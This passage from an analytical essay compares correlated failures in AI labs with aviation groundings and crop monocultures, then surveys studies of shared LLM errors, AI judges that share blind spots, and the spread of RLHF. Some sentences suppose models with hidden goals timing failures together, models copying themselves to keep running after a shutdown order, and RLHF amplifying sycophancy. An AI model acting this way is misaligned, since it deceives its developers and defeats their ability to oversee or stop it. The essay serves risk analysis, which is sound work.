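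Regulators could also ground the 737 MAX without halting air travel, because it made up less than 2% of the world's jets. Airlines could cancel some flights and use other types for many of the rest. Far more aircraft were affected in the A320 case, but the old software was still available and worked. Both responses depended on having an alternative. If every airline had flown only the 737 MAX, a 20-month grounding would have stopped air travel, and governments would have been under great pressure to let the aircraft fly.

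A shared design also lets airlines learn from one another's failures, which is perhaps the best argument that aviation offers for sharing. Suppose ten airlines each fly a different design, and each design has a lethal defect that only a crash will reveal. Finding all ten defects takes ten crashes. If the airlines all fly one design with one such defect, all ten can learn of it from the first crash, provided that they ground their planes before another one crashes.

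The argument applies most directly to airlines that buy the same aircraft. Boeing and Airbus share certification rules and accident findings, but they don't share a flight-control system, so the A320 recall left Boeing's aircraft in service. Manufacturers sometimes even put dissimilar flight computers in the same aircraft so that a single fault won't disable them all. AI labs are more like Boeing and Airbus than like airlines. Companies that build products on a lab's model are closer to the airlines, and they could all benefit at once when the lab repairs the model. Aviation's record therefore supports common rules and shared findings more strongly than it supports training every lab's models the same way.

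### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

So far, serious AI incidents have mostly come one at a time, as aviation accidents do. The breaches during Irregular's tests, for example, were spread over months. But an AI failure can spread faster than a mechanical one. Ice has to form on each aircraft separately, whereas anyone who finds a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards can post it online, and it may work on every copy of that model the same day. If models with hidden goals were waiting for a good opportunity, they might also time their failures to coincide.

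A lab that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off in minutes, which is easier than grounding a fleet of aircraft. But it can't recall a model whose files have been published or stolen, and a model capable of copying itself elsewhere might keep running after a shutdown order. Aviation regulators also work within a treaty that almost every country has joined, and AI has no equivalent. Withdrawing one lab's model would be tolerable if customers could switch to another's, but a defect shared by all the leading models would make withdrawal much less tolerable.

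Lessons may transfer less well between labs than between airlines. Airlines with the same type of aircraft have the same software, but labs that use RLHF still have different models, so one lab's repair might not work at another. Labs also have more trouble confirming that a repair worked. Engineers could find and rewrite the software rule that made the 737 MAX dive, but if a lab retrains a model after it misbehaves, the bad behaviour may disappear from tests while its cause remains.

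The comparison with aviation is weakest where the first serious AI accident cannot be undone. Aviation became safe partly by learning from those 645 fatal accidents, which killed more than 30,000 people on board. The industry survived each accident and could apply what investigators found. If one AI failure were enough to cause an irreversible catastrophe, investigation and repair afterwards would be worthless, and so would a shared design's ability to spread the lesson. Common practices would then have to make the first failure less likely, through better testing before release and learning from near misses.

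ASIAS is a more useful model for this than crash investigation, but near misses help only if they resemble the disaster to be prevented and someone acts on them. At Washington, FAA reviewers examined 874 automatically generated reports of possible conflicts from June 2022 to May 2025 and classified none as a near midair collision, even though pilots and controllers were reporting close calls. Homendy attributes this to subjective reviews that focused largely on compliance. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA adopt an objective definition of a close encounter and keep a public database of them. Labs that pool their near misses would face the same problem, because a lab that decides for itself what counts as a near miss can repeatedly overlook the same warning.

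## Crop uniformity and epidemics

Crop diseases can spread much faster than fleet-wide aircraft defects caused accidents. In the summer of 1970, a fungus spread through American maize from Florida to Minnesota because most of the plants shared a weakness. This epidemic, southern corn leaf blight, is a standard example of the danger of monoculture, the growing of one uniform crop. Computer scientists have borrowed the term to write about "algorithmic monoculture".

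### A trait that saved labour

Hybrid maize seed comes from crossing two inbred lines. Seed companies used to pay workers to pull the pollen-shedding tassels off one line so that it couldn't fertilise itself. Breeders then found a Texas variety with sterile pollen. Plants inherit this trait from the mother because it lies in the cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus. If the mother line had Texas cytoplasm, nobody had to remove its tassels, and a gene from the father line made the farmer's plants fertile again. Other sterile cytoplasms existed, but the Texas kind held up in hot weather, according to Shike's *When the Corn Died*. By 1970 it was in an estimated 85–90% of US maize, as Bauer reports in *The Corn Blight Problem*.

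Each of the choices behind that figure was sensible. The seed companies saved wages, and farmers got hybrids that grew as well as any others. A farmer in 1965 would have seen no benefit from insisting on normal cytoplasm. But the gene that made the pollen sterile also made the plant susceptible to one race, or strain, of the fungus. Donald Duvick, chief maize breeder at the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred, told Minnesota Public Radio in *Crop seeds, part 1* (1984) that breeders had not known this.

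The official inquiry, the National Research Council's *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops* (1972), concluded that American maize plants had in one sense become "as alike as identical twins" (quoted in Doyle, *Corn Disease Panics Stock Market, U.S. President*, 2001). It found that hybrids on 71% of the maize area drew on just six inbred lines. But counting lines would not have revealed the main danger. The plant pathologist Arthur Hooker pointed out in spring 1970 that American hybrids came from many inbred lines and varied genetically, yet nearly all had the same cytoplasm. The National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) notes that genetically dissimilar plants can all be vulnerable if they share one fatal trait. American chestnut trees varied a great deal, and a single fungus still destroyed nearly all of them, though the council calls such cases unusual.

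### Warnings before the epidemic

Breeders in the Philippines had noticed the fungus damaging maize with Texas cytoplasm as early as 1957, and published reports in 1962 and 1965. According to Doyle, both Duvick and Hooker followed these up. Duvick knew of no such susceptibility in the United States and suggested that the Philippine environment was weakening the plants. In 1963 Hooker's team tested the same inbred lines, with and without Texas cytoplasm, against the fungus in Illinois. Both versions did equally well, and the team didn't publish the result. The comparison was fair, but it used American strains of the fungus rather than the race that later caused the epidemic, so it could not have exposed the problem.

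A second warning came from Wisconsin, where a different fungus was causing a disease called yellow leaf blight. Gayle Worf and Deane Arny planted inbred lines that differed only in their cytoplasm, and only those with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible. In autumn 1968 Worf advised seed producers to return to normal cytoplasm for vulnerable sites. As he recalls in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025), the industry's main distributor of inbred seed stood up and berated him. One company, Funk Brothers, switched back to an older kind of hybrid at about that time.

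*Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (Balint-Kurti and Pataky, 2024) rejects the common view that the industry made a grievous mistake, and calls the epidemic an unusual and unlucky result of a useful technology. That seems fair to the breeders who adopted Texas cytoplasm, since diseases rarely depend on cytoplasm. It is less convincing as a defence of the industry after 1968, when breeders had evidence from a controlled comparison that the trait carried a risk. Planting some normal seed everywhere would have limited losses at low cost, although it would have meant paying people to remove tassels again.

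### The 1970 season

The new race of the fungus, race T, appeared in scattered fields in Illinois, Indiana and Iowa in 1969. Hooker noticed the symptoms that autumn, but companies had already harvested the seed for 1970. In February 1970 the blight was in southern Florida, and by mid-June it had reached most of Mississippi. The fungus produced a new generation about every ten days, and moist winds carried its spores into the Corn Belt, the main maize-growing region of the Midwest. On August 1 the US Department of Agriculture was still predicting a record harvest. By the end of the month the blight had reached Minnesota and Ontario.

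Bauer estimates that the blight, together with drought in some areas, cut the harvest by about 700 million bushels from a forecast of 4.8 billion, or roughly 15%. Balint-Kurti and Pataky put the loss at about 16%, worth some $8 billion in today's money. Shike gives a much higher figure of 25%. Some southern states lost more than half their crop. The national loss was much smaller than the share of plants that were susceptible because the fungus also needed warm, damp weather, and drought in the western Corn Belt limited it.

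Even so, the loss hardly stands out in the long record of American maize yields. A commenter quoted in the Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog's *Blight is right* (2012) had shown an audience of crop researchers about 70 years of yields without dates, and nobody could pick out 1970. According to Duvick's *Genetic Diversity in Major Farm Crops on the Farm and in Reserve*, yields had been rising by about 3% a year, so a 15% loss equalled about five years' progress. This is a good argument for modern hybrids but a weaker one for Texas cytoplasm, which made seed easier to produce but did not itself raise yields.

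### Seed in reserve

The industry already had a remedy, because breeders still had normal cytoplasm in their stocks and seed companies knew how to produce hybrids from it. The companies hired people to pull tassels again, and some grew extra seed over the winter in Mexico, Hawaii and Argentina. According to North Dakota State University's *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects*, the replacement hybrids performed less well than the old ones but resisted the disease.

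There wasn't enough of this seed for 1971. Doyle says there was only enough to plant about 23% of the crop. Shike, who includes partly resistant seed, says about half. Companies sent some of the new seed to the South, hoping to keep the fungus from spreading north, and sold susceptible seed where the blight had been mild. Many Midwestern farmers got a blend of the two.

The 1971 harvest set a yield record, partly because of the replacement seed. Bauer considers the weather the most important factor, because a warm, dry spring allowed early planting and a cool midsummer then slowed the fungus. If 1971 had brought a second warm, wet summer, farmers might have run short of both resistant seed and time. By 1972 there was enough resistant seed for everyone.

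The government opened its maize reserves in August 1970, and surpluses from earlier years and other grains made up much of the shortfall. The biologist Garrison Wilkes, whom Doyle quotes, observed that the same loss would have been disastrous in Guatemala or Kenya, where people got half their calories from maize. The harm from a given failure depended on reserves, just as it depended on spare aircraft when regulators grounded the 737 MAX.

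Duvick surveyed American crop breeders in 1981 to find out what they had in reserve. Farmers could already buy 454 maize hybrids, including many that few of them planted. Another 7,642 were in advanced trials, with tens of thousands more at earlier stages. The six most popular inbred lines' share of the maize crop had fallen from 71% to 43% in about a decade. Duvick worked for a seed company and had an interest in a reassuring answer, and the National Research Council cites a critic who noted that new varieties often have the same ancestors. But Duvick also gives examples of the reserves working. When sorghum downy mildew began to attack Texas maize, breeders found resistance in several ordinary Corn Belt lines but none in a series of exotic lines from the Caribbean and Central America, which had looked like the better source of variety.

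A reserve also has to be large enough to use. Bangladesh had its first outbreak of wheat blast in 2016 and released a resistant variety soon afterwards. *Mix and manage* (Krupnik, Harun-Or-Rashid and colleagues, 2024) reports that eight years after the outbreak, farmers still needed more seed of this variety than was available.

### Variety in the field

Seed reserves help after an epidemic has started, but planting different varieties together may prevent one. The best-known test took place in Yunnan, in southwestern China, where farmers grew glutinous rice that sold well but was very susceptible to rice blast, a fungal disease. Zhu Youyong and his colleagues had them plant rows of it among rows of resistant hybrid rice, and compared the results with varieties grown alone. The trial began in 1998 and covered about 3,300 hectares in 1999, according to the Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog's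 *Feet of clay* (2007).

The results appeared in *Nature* in 2000. According to *Rice Today*, blast was 94% less severe in glutinous rice planted among the hybrids than in glutinous rice planted alone, and the yield was 89% higher. By the end of the experiment, farmers had stopped spraying fungicide. ECHO, an agricultural development organisation, notes that better light for the taller glutinous plants may explain part of the extra yield. The farmers harvested by hand, so they could easily separate the two kinds of grain.

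These figures describe the susceptible variety, not the whole field. *Rice Varieties Intercropping Induced Soil Metabolic and Microbial Recruiting* reports a later trial in which the glutinous rice's disease index fell by 69% when it grew among hybrids, but the resistant hybrid showed no significant change. *Optimizing Cultivation Patterns for Rice Blast Control* (Fang, Zhou and colleagues) found that the best mixture of the same two varieties had 12 to 19 resistant plants for each susceptible one. The glutinous rice did well largely because it was rare and its neighbours were hard for the fungus to infect. Even in the original study, some pairs of varieties did not control the disease. *The genetic identity of neighboring plants in intraspecific mixtures modulates disease susceptibility* (Pélissier, Ballini and colleagues, 2023) describes the effect of mixtures in the field as highly variable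 and often unpredictable.

Japan's Niigata Prefecture made its rice crop more genetically diverse without giving up a uniform product. Its farmers grew Koshihikari, a rice famous for its taste but very susceptible to blast, a fungal disease. Breeders produced several lines that tasted the same but had different resistance genes. In 2005 the prefecture replaced all its Koshihikari, on 94,000 hectares, with a blend of four lines. Officials monitored which races of the fungus were spreading and changed the resistant lines every two or three years, before any race could adapt to them. *Long-term blast control in high eating quality rice using multilines* (Ishikawa, Kuroda and colleagues, 2022) reports that the average occurrence of leaf blast fell from 46% in the decade before the change to under 10% in the 15 years after.

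This was a before-and-after comparison, so it can't separate the effect of mixing and rotating lines from the effect of adding resistance genes. The scheme also depended on knowing which disease to expect. The lines were nearly identical apart from their resistance genes, so an unknown weakness elsewhere in the plant, like the one in Texas cytoplasm, could still have affected them all.

### Fungi, flaws and attackers

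Unlike a crop disease, a flaw in an AI training method does not multiply, evolve or spread from one lab to the next. If five labs use RLHF and human raters miss the same kind of error at each, the flaw is more like a crop's sensitivity to drought. A dry year damages every field, but the damage does not spread between them. Labs with different methods might still benefit from failing under different conditions, but they would not get the extra protection that the Yunnan farmers got from surrounding a vulnerable plant with resistant ones. The nearest equivalent to that protection might be an AI agent whose model refuses a harmful instruction that has been passing from agent to agent, and so stops it from spreading further.

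People who attack AI models are more like the fungus, because they adapt to their target. AI systems that search for weaknesses, as OpenAI's models did in the Hugging Face breach, might also adapt. The more widely labs use a safeguard, the more an attacker gains by breaking it. The chance of a shared failure, c, was fixed in the five-lab model, but with an adaptive adversary it would tend to rise as more labs adopt the same defence.

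The maize fungus shows how an obscure weakness can become dangerous when the plants that have it become popular. Condon, Elliott and colleagues (2018), in *Clues to an Evolutionary Mystery*, found the genes for race T's toxin in ancestral species, which suggests that the genes are much older than hybrid maize. If so, the fungus's relatives carried these genes long before there were millions of hectares of maize vulnerable to the toxin. The fungus that causes yellow leaf blight, which produces a toxin with the same target, appeared at about the same time as race T.

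Suppose an attacker needs 100 days to break any one lab's safeguard. If five labs have unrelated safeguards, breaking all of them takes 500 days. Against an attacker who needs to break all five, a shared safeguard is better only if it takes more than 500 days to break, but against an attacker who needs to break only one, it is better if it takes more than 100. In practice, some attacks developed against one model also work on others, so five separate safeguards would probably last less than 500 days.

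Human attackers are also more dangerous than a fungus because they can keep a weakness secret and use it against every lab on the same day. Race T damaged the first plants it infected, which revealed its presence in 1969. The Niigata officials could watch new races spread and had to choose each seed mixture at least two years ahead. Defenders against human attackers could rarely wait that long.

As with aircraft, one remedy could serve everyone. Once pathologists had traced the blight to Texas cytoplasm, they could give every maize grower the same advice. AI labs would have difficulty finding a safe replacement. Normal maize seed was safe because it predated the trait that made the crop vulnerable. An earlier AI model would not be safe if the lab had trained it by the same flawed method, so the lab would need a different kind of alternative, such as the alignment methods that Dung and Mai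 suggest holding in reserve. It would also need staff who could use that alternative at full scale, as the seed companies could when they went back to pulling tassels.

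## Algorithmic monoculture and measured error correlation

Uniformity in decision-making can be harmful even without a shock, whereas Texas cytoplasm did little damage to American maize until race T arrived. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, define algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers all relying on the same algorithm. They prove that a more accurate algorithm can leave everyone who adopts it worse off, even though each had a good reason to adopt it.

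### Two firms and one algorithm

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. They choose in random order, and each hires the available candidate it ranks highest. A firm can get its ranking from its own staff, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or from an outside vendor's algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives the same ranking to both firms if they both use it.

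Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. Each firm's staff rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of each firm's hire under the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings in which rankings with more pairs of candidates in the wrong order are less likely.

| Who uses the algorithm | Firm A's average hire | Firm B's average hire |
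|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 6.21 | 6.21 |
| Only firm A | 6.38 | 6.15 |
| Both firms | 6.18 | 6.18 |

Firm A gains by adopting the algorithm, and firm B then gains by following, but both end up with 6.18, slightly less than before the algorithm existed. The average hire of whichever firm hires first rises from 7.14 to 7.35. But the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's next choice, who is worth 5.00 on average, compared with 5.27 when both firms relied on their own staff. The second hire was better then because the second firm's staff sometimes found a good candidate whom the first firm had overlooked.

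The loss is small and, in this example, occurs only in a narrow range. If the algorithm put the best candidate first less than about 59.3% of the time, the second firm would do better to keep its own staff. Above about 60.5%, both firms would be better off sharing the algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that under the Mallows model a harmful range exists for any level of staff accuracy. With a different ranking model, they give a case where total value falls by about 4%.

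Their general theorem needs two conditions. When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either must be better, on average, than the second choice on the same ranking. The firm that hires second must also do better when the firm ahead of it chooses less accurately. Many standard models meet both conditions, but some don't. In the Plackett–Luce model, which fills each place in a ranking by a fresh draw from the remaining candidates, a shared ranking is as good as an equally accurate independent one, so firms should use the most accurate ranking available. In one case with 15 candidates, a shared ranking is better than independent ones.

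*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that firms pursuing their own interests still achieve at least half of the best possible total value. The result holds for any number of firms and sources of advice, provided that no candidate has a negative value and every source is more likely than not to rank any two candidates correctly. The guarantee fails if the advice can be systematically wrong without restriction, so it offers little reassurance about a shared blind spot.

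AI labs don't compete for a fixed pool of safe outcomes, so the hiring result doesn't apply to them directly. The closest parallel is probably a search for faults. If two teams can each investigate one suspected fault, and both work from the same ranked list, the second team investigates the second entry on that list instead of a choice from an independent ranking. The incentive problem does apply to labs. Much as in the bank regulator's dilemma, the choice that is safest for each lab may not be safest for everyone.

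### Counting the people whom every system fails

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, were concerned with the candidates. A job applicant whom one employer's software wrongly rejects can apply elsewhere, but that doesn't help if every employer's software makes the same mistake. They call this outcome homogenization and measure it, for k systems with failure rates f₁ to fₖ, as

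H = (share of people whom all k systems fail) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

The denominator of H is the share of people whom every system would fail if the systems' failures were independent. Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 20% of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes were independent, all three would reject 0.8% of those applicants. If all three actually reject 4%, H is 5. If the lenders all used the same software, they would all reject the same 20%, and H would be 25.

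Dividing by the expected rate lets us compare systems with different accuracies, but the resulting ratio does not show how large the risk is. In the earlier example of five labs with one shared method, the chance that all five fail is 4%, and H is about 55,000. If the shared cause were a hundred times rarer, that chance would drop to 0.04%, but H would rise to about 113,000, because each lab's own failure rate would also fall. For assessing catastrophic risk, the numerator, which is the chance that all the labs fail, is therefore the first number to check.

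Bommasani and colleagues tested whether systems with shared components fail the same people more often. They trained simple models on loan records and census surveys to predict, for example, whether a person had a job or health insurance. They compared models trained on the same records with models each trained on separate records from the same source. Sharing records generally raised H, though separate records sometimes gave equal or higher values. The error rates barely changed, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the effect. The difference between the two conditions shrank as the datasets grew, which suggests that two labs would gain little independence by training on separate but enormous samples of the internet.

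A second set of experiments partly contradicted the hypothesis. The team built models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, either by adapting CLIP, a large existing image model, or by training from scratch on the celebrity photographs. They expected the models trained from scratch to have the lowest H, but those models had the highest. The team conjectured that these models had all picked up quirks of the one small dataset, whereas CLIP's much broader training protected the models built on it.

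The results for text were closer to the prediction, but the number of shared parameters (the numerical values a model learns) was a poor guide to H. One method of adapting a language model left 99.92% of its parameters unchanged and another changed all of them, yet both gave about the same H. A lab that trains its own model from scratch therefore can't assume that its failures will be independent of other labs'.

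### How often language models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured error correlation across more than 350 language models. They looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer. This avoids treating two good models as similar just because both are usually right. On Helm, a set of tests run by Stanford, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On harder questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

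Having the same developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2 points on Helm. A shared architecture, which the team could identify only for the Hugging Face models, added about 8 points. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed more often than two average models, by 5 points on the Hugging Face questions and 13.5 points on Helm. So the best models from different companies tended to make the same mistakes. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had publicly stated any connection between them.

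The team also had 20 language models rate real CVs to test the trade-off in the hiring model. In their simulated job market, firms that all used one randomly chosen language model were the worst at hiring the best applicants. Firms did best when they used the newest model from each of several companies. Those models made more similar errors than a random selection would have, but in this test their higher accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

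Using different models did little to help applicants whom the models rated poorly. If 20 firms each interviewed a random quarter of applicants, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable and rightly rejected.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research on other questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Human forecasters are still a fairer standard than chance, because an unexpected event can make them wrong together too.

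### AI models as judges

Correlated errors matter most directly when one model checks another's work. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) to study this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same answer, based on the probabilities they give to every option. Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair would agree if they spread their wrong answers evenly. Two models that are each right 80% of the time on questions with five options should agree 65% of the time. If they agree 79% of the time, CAPA is the excess agreement, 0.14, divided by the largest possible excess, 0.35, which gives 0.4. Independent models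 score 0, and identical, fully confident ones score 1.

The team had nine models judge written answers from 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it. This bias remained after the team controlled for accuracy, which could have explained some of the pattern because more accurate models deserve higher marks and may also resemble a good judge. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). According to Kim and colleagues, this can happen because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Choosing a judge from another company reduces the problem only if the two companies' models make different mistakes.

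Adding AI judges may not help much either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined 319 cases in which a majority of judges reached the wrong verdict. In 150 of them, removing one cluster of similar judges corrected the verdict.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. CAPA rose with accuracy, and the trend was stronger among models further trained to follow instructions. This is worrying for oversight because, as models improve, people find it harder to spot their mistakes and rely more on AI judges, while those judges become more likely to share the models' blind spots.

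### From pairs to whole groups

Most of these measurements compare two models at a time, but the all-failure condition depends on how often every model fails at once, which pairwise figures can't determine. Suppose three models, A, B and C, each get two of four questions wrong. All three might fail question 1, and each might also fail a different one of the remaining questions. Alternatively, A and B might fail question 1, A and C question 2, and B and C question 3. In both cases, any two models share exactly one failed question, but all three fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first case and on none in the second.

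Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all failed the same problem. All 67 failed 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. Chen attributes the excess to a common cause that pairwise statistics don't capture, much like c in the five-lab model. With so few joint failures, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%, and a few errors in the answer key would noticeably change the measured rate.

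### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

Even unrelated models will tend to miss the hardest questions in a test. More accurate models answer the easy questions correctly, so their remaining errors may coincide simply because only hard questions are left. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same kind of data and accounted for the difficulty of each question. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

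This result is inconclusive because Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation between the models seemed to vanish, but it reappeared when the analysis included a wider range of models. They concluded that the Helm data can't show whether those models are a monoculture. In the Hugging Face data, models clustered by developer and family in a way that differences in skill didn't explain, which is better evidence of real similarity. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues had found that similarity was only slightly greater on harder questions.

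Models are also more likely to choose some wrong answers than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%.

A faulty answer key could produce the same pattern, since good models would agree on the true answer and all be marked wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in a test of rough numerical estimates. An audit flagged 5.5% of the key's answers as possible mistakes, but removing them changed the models' average shared error by only about 5%. Faulty keys were therefore not the main cause in that test, although they could matter more among the few questions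 that the best models still get wrong.

The reason models fail together affects the remedy, though it makes no difference to the harm for someone who depends on them. If a problem is too hard for present models, labs using different methods will probably all fail on it, and only better models will help. If the failure comes from a shared dataset or training method, using different ones might prevent it.

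### Wrong answers and dangerous behaviour

None of these studies measured catastrophic failures or varied a lab's safety method while keeping everything else the same. A model usually gets a legal question wrong because it lacks some knowledge, but it may have all the knowledge it needs and still help an attacker or hide its goals from its developers. Two models could therefore make the same mistakes about Colombian law and still behave differently under pressure, as the three Anthropic models did when they ended up on the open internet.

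Like the maize hybrids with Texas cytoplasm, models could also differ on thousands of test questions and still share one dangerous tendency. The studies are good evidence that models from different companies don't necessarily make independent errors, but they provide an estimate of c only for tasks like the ones tested. The results on AI judges come closest to a safety failure, because a monitor that misses the same flaw as the model it is checking provides no protection against that flaw.

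### Training models to fail on different inputs

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies whether developers could deliberately reduce joint failures. Its method aims to produce k models that are each accurate, as in ordinary training, but that also have a low chance of all being wrong about the same input.

Models can fail together for two reasons. Sometimes the training data lack what the models need. If a lender's records contain nobody from a small group of reliable borrowers, every model trained on those records may reject that group, and training more models on the same records won't help. In other cases, the data are adequate but a model fails because of random choices during training, such as its starting values. Retraining with a different random seed, the number that fixes those choices, may give the right answer.

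Their guarantee deals with the second cause. It applies to a training procedure that is "replicable", meaning that with the same seed it gives the same answer about an input on two different samples of data, except with some small probability ρ. Let q be the chance that a single run gets that input wrong, where q is below one half. If a developer trains k models on one dataset with fresh seeds, then

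P(all k models are wrong) ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of the datasets that the developer might have drawn. With q at 5%, ρ at 0.0001 and five models, the bound is about 1 in 62,000, and it holds for at least 99% of datasets. In the other 1%, all five models could be wrong together.

The main drawback of replicability is the amount of data it needs. That amount grows at roughly the square of 1/ρ or faster, so a very small ρ requires an extremely large amount. Unless a developer needs replicability for some other reason, Cohen and colleagues recommend the simpler approach of giving each model its own separate portion of the data. The chance that all k models fail on an input is then qᵏ, but the developer needs k times as much data to keep every model as accurate as before. Cohen and colleagues also proved that some extra data is unavoidable in the worst case, because no training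 procedure can recover information that the data don't contain.

Ordinary changes of seed seem to achieve much less than the theorem guarantees. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* compared two AI judges that had the same base model and the same further training but different seeds. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, higher than the average of 0.24 between different models in the study. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because those judges weren't designed to be replicable. The theorem also covers only yes-or-no classification, and extending it to systems that generate text is left to future work.

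If the amount of data is fixed, making developers' models more independent also makes each one less accurate. Suppose two labs use identical models that are wrong on 1% of inputs. They then split the data, and each trains a weaker model that is wrong on 2%. If the new errors are independent, the chance that both labs are wrong about an input (the all-failure condition) falls from 1% to 0.04%, but the chance that at least one is wrong (the any-failure condition) rises from 1% to almost 4%.

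## How frontier developers converged on RLHF

Labs can share training methods as well as training data. Between 2020 and 2024, the leading labs adopted much the same method for turning a language model into an assistant, with RLHF at its centre. Researchers have since tested many of the resulting models for the same faults, which gives some evidence of whether similar training leads to shared faults.

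### From raw text to an assistant

Pretraining teaches a model only to predict text, so the base model contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use. It may respond to a question with five more questions, because questions often come in lists in the text it was trained on. Developers call all training after this stage post-training.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the lab trains the base model on examples of good answers. Next, the lab shows people pairs of answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. Choosing is quicker than writing, so a lab can collect a great many choices. It uses them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. Labs commonly fit these scores with the Bradley–Terry model:

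P(raters prefer answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, raters should split evenly. If A leads by one point, 73% should choose it.

Finally, the lab adjusts the assistant to produce answers that score highly. Pushing for the score alone would reward strange answers that the reward model happens to overrate, so the lab also penalises the assistant for moving too far from its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the ideal result of this step:

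new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × r)

Here β is how strongly the lab optimizes for reward. A slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the assistant. Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction 55% of the time. If all agreeing answers get one score and all corrections another, the trained assistant will agree 41% of the time with β at 5, and 65% of the time with β at 10. If the starting model never agreed with the mistake, training would have nothing to amplify.

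Direct preference optimization, which Stanford researchers introduced in 2023, removes the reward model. It inverts the last formula to infer an answer's reward from how much training has raised or lowered its probability. The lab can then adjust the assistant until the inferred rewards predict the raters' choices. AI feedback (RLAIF) changes only who compares the answers. Anthropic combined it with human feedback for Claude 2, where people judged helpfulness and AI judged harmlessness, according to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). Neither variant corrects a bias in the comparisons.

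### How the recipe spread

RLHF in its modern form goes back to a joint 2017 paper from OpenAI and DeepMind by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Tom Brown, Miljan Martic, Shane Legg and Dario Amodei. They trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots by having people choose between short clips of the programs' behaviour.

OpenAI then applied the method to language. In September 2020 it published text-summarising models trained on human comparisons, and in March 2022 it described InstructGPT, an assistant that followed instructions. Raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times larger. Anthropic described training an assistant with RLHF in April 2022, and DeepMind followed in September with a dialogue agent called Sparrow. Meta described its use of RLHF for Llama 2 in July 2023, and the Chinese company Alibaba did the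 same for Qwen that September. By July 2024 Meta had switched to direct preference optimization for Llama 3, but it still trained the model first on supervised examples and then on preferences.

Publication let any lab copy the method, and people who changed jobs took their experience with them. Amodei and Brown left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic in 2021. Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and then, in 2024, to Anthropic, where he co-authored *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Half of the 2017 paper's authors have thus worked on safety or research at Anthropic, a competitor of the two companies that produced the paper.

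The labs also shared some of the data. Anthropic released many of its raters' comparisons, and Meta used them to train Llama 2's reward models, along with comparisons from OpenAI and more than a million that Meta collected itself. A bias among Anthropic's raters could have reached a Meta product this way. Labs sometimes recruited raters from the same places too. Anthropic hired raters on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and OpenAI found its InstructGPT raters there and through Scale AI, a data-labelling company.

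RLHF spread because, like Texas cytoplasm, it benefited each adopter immediately. Dung and Mai observe that it costs a moderate amount, can be added to other kinds of fine-tuning and makes an erratic base model much easier to use. It also reduces insults and other behaviour that a company would want to avoid even if it cared nothing about catastrophic risk.

### What had changed by 2026

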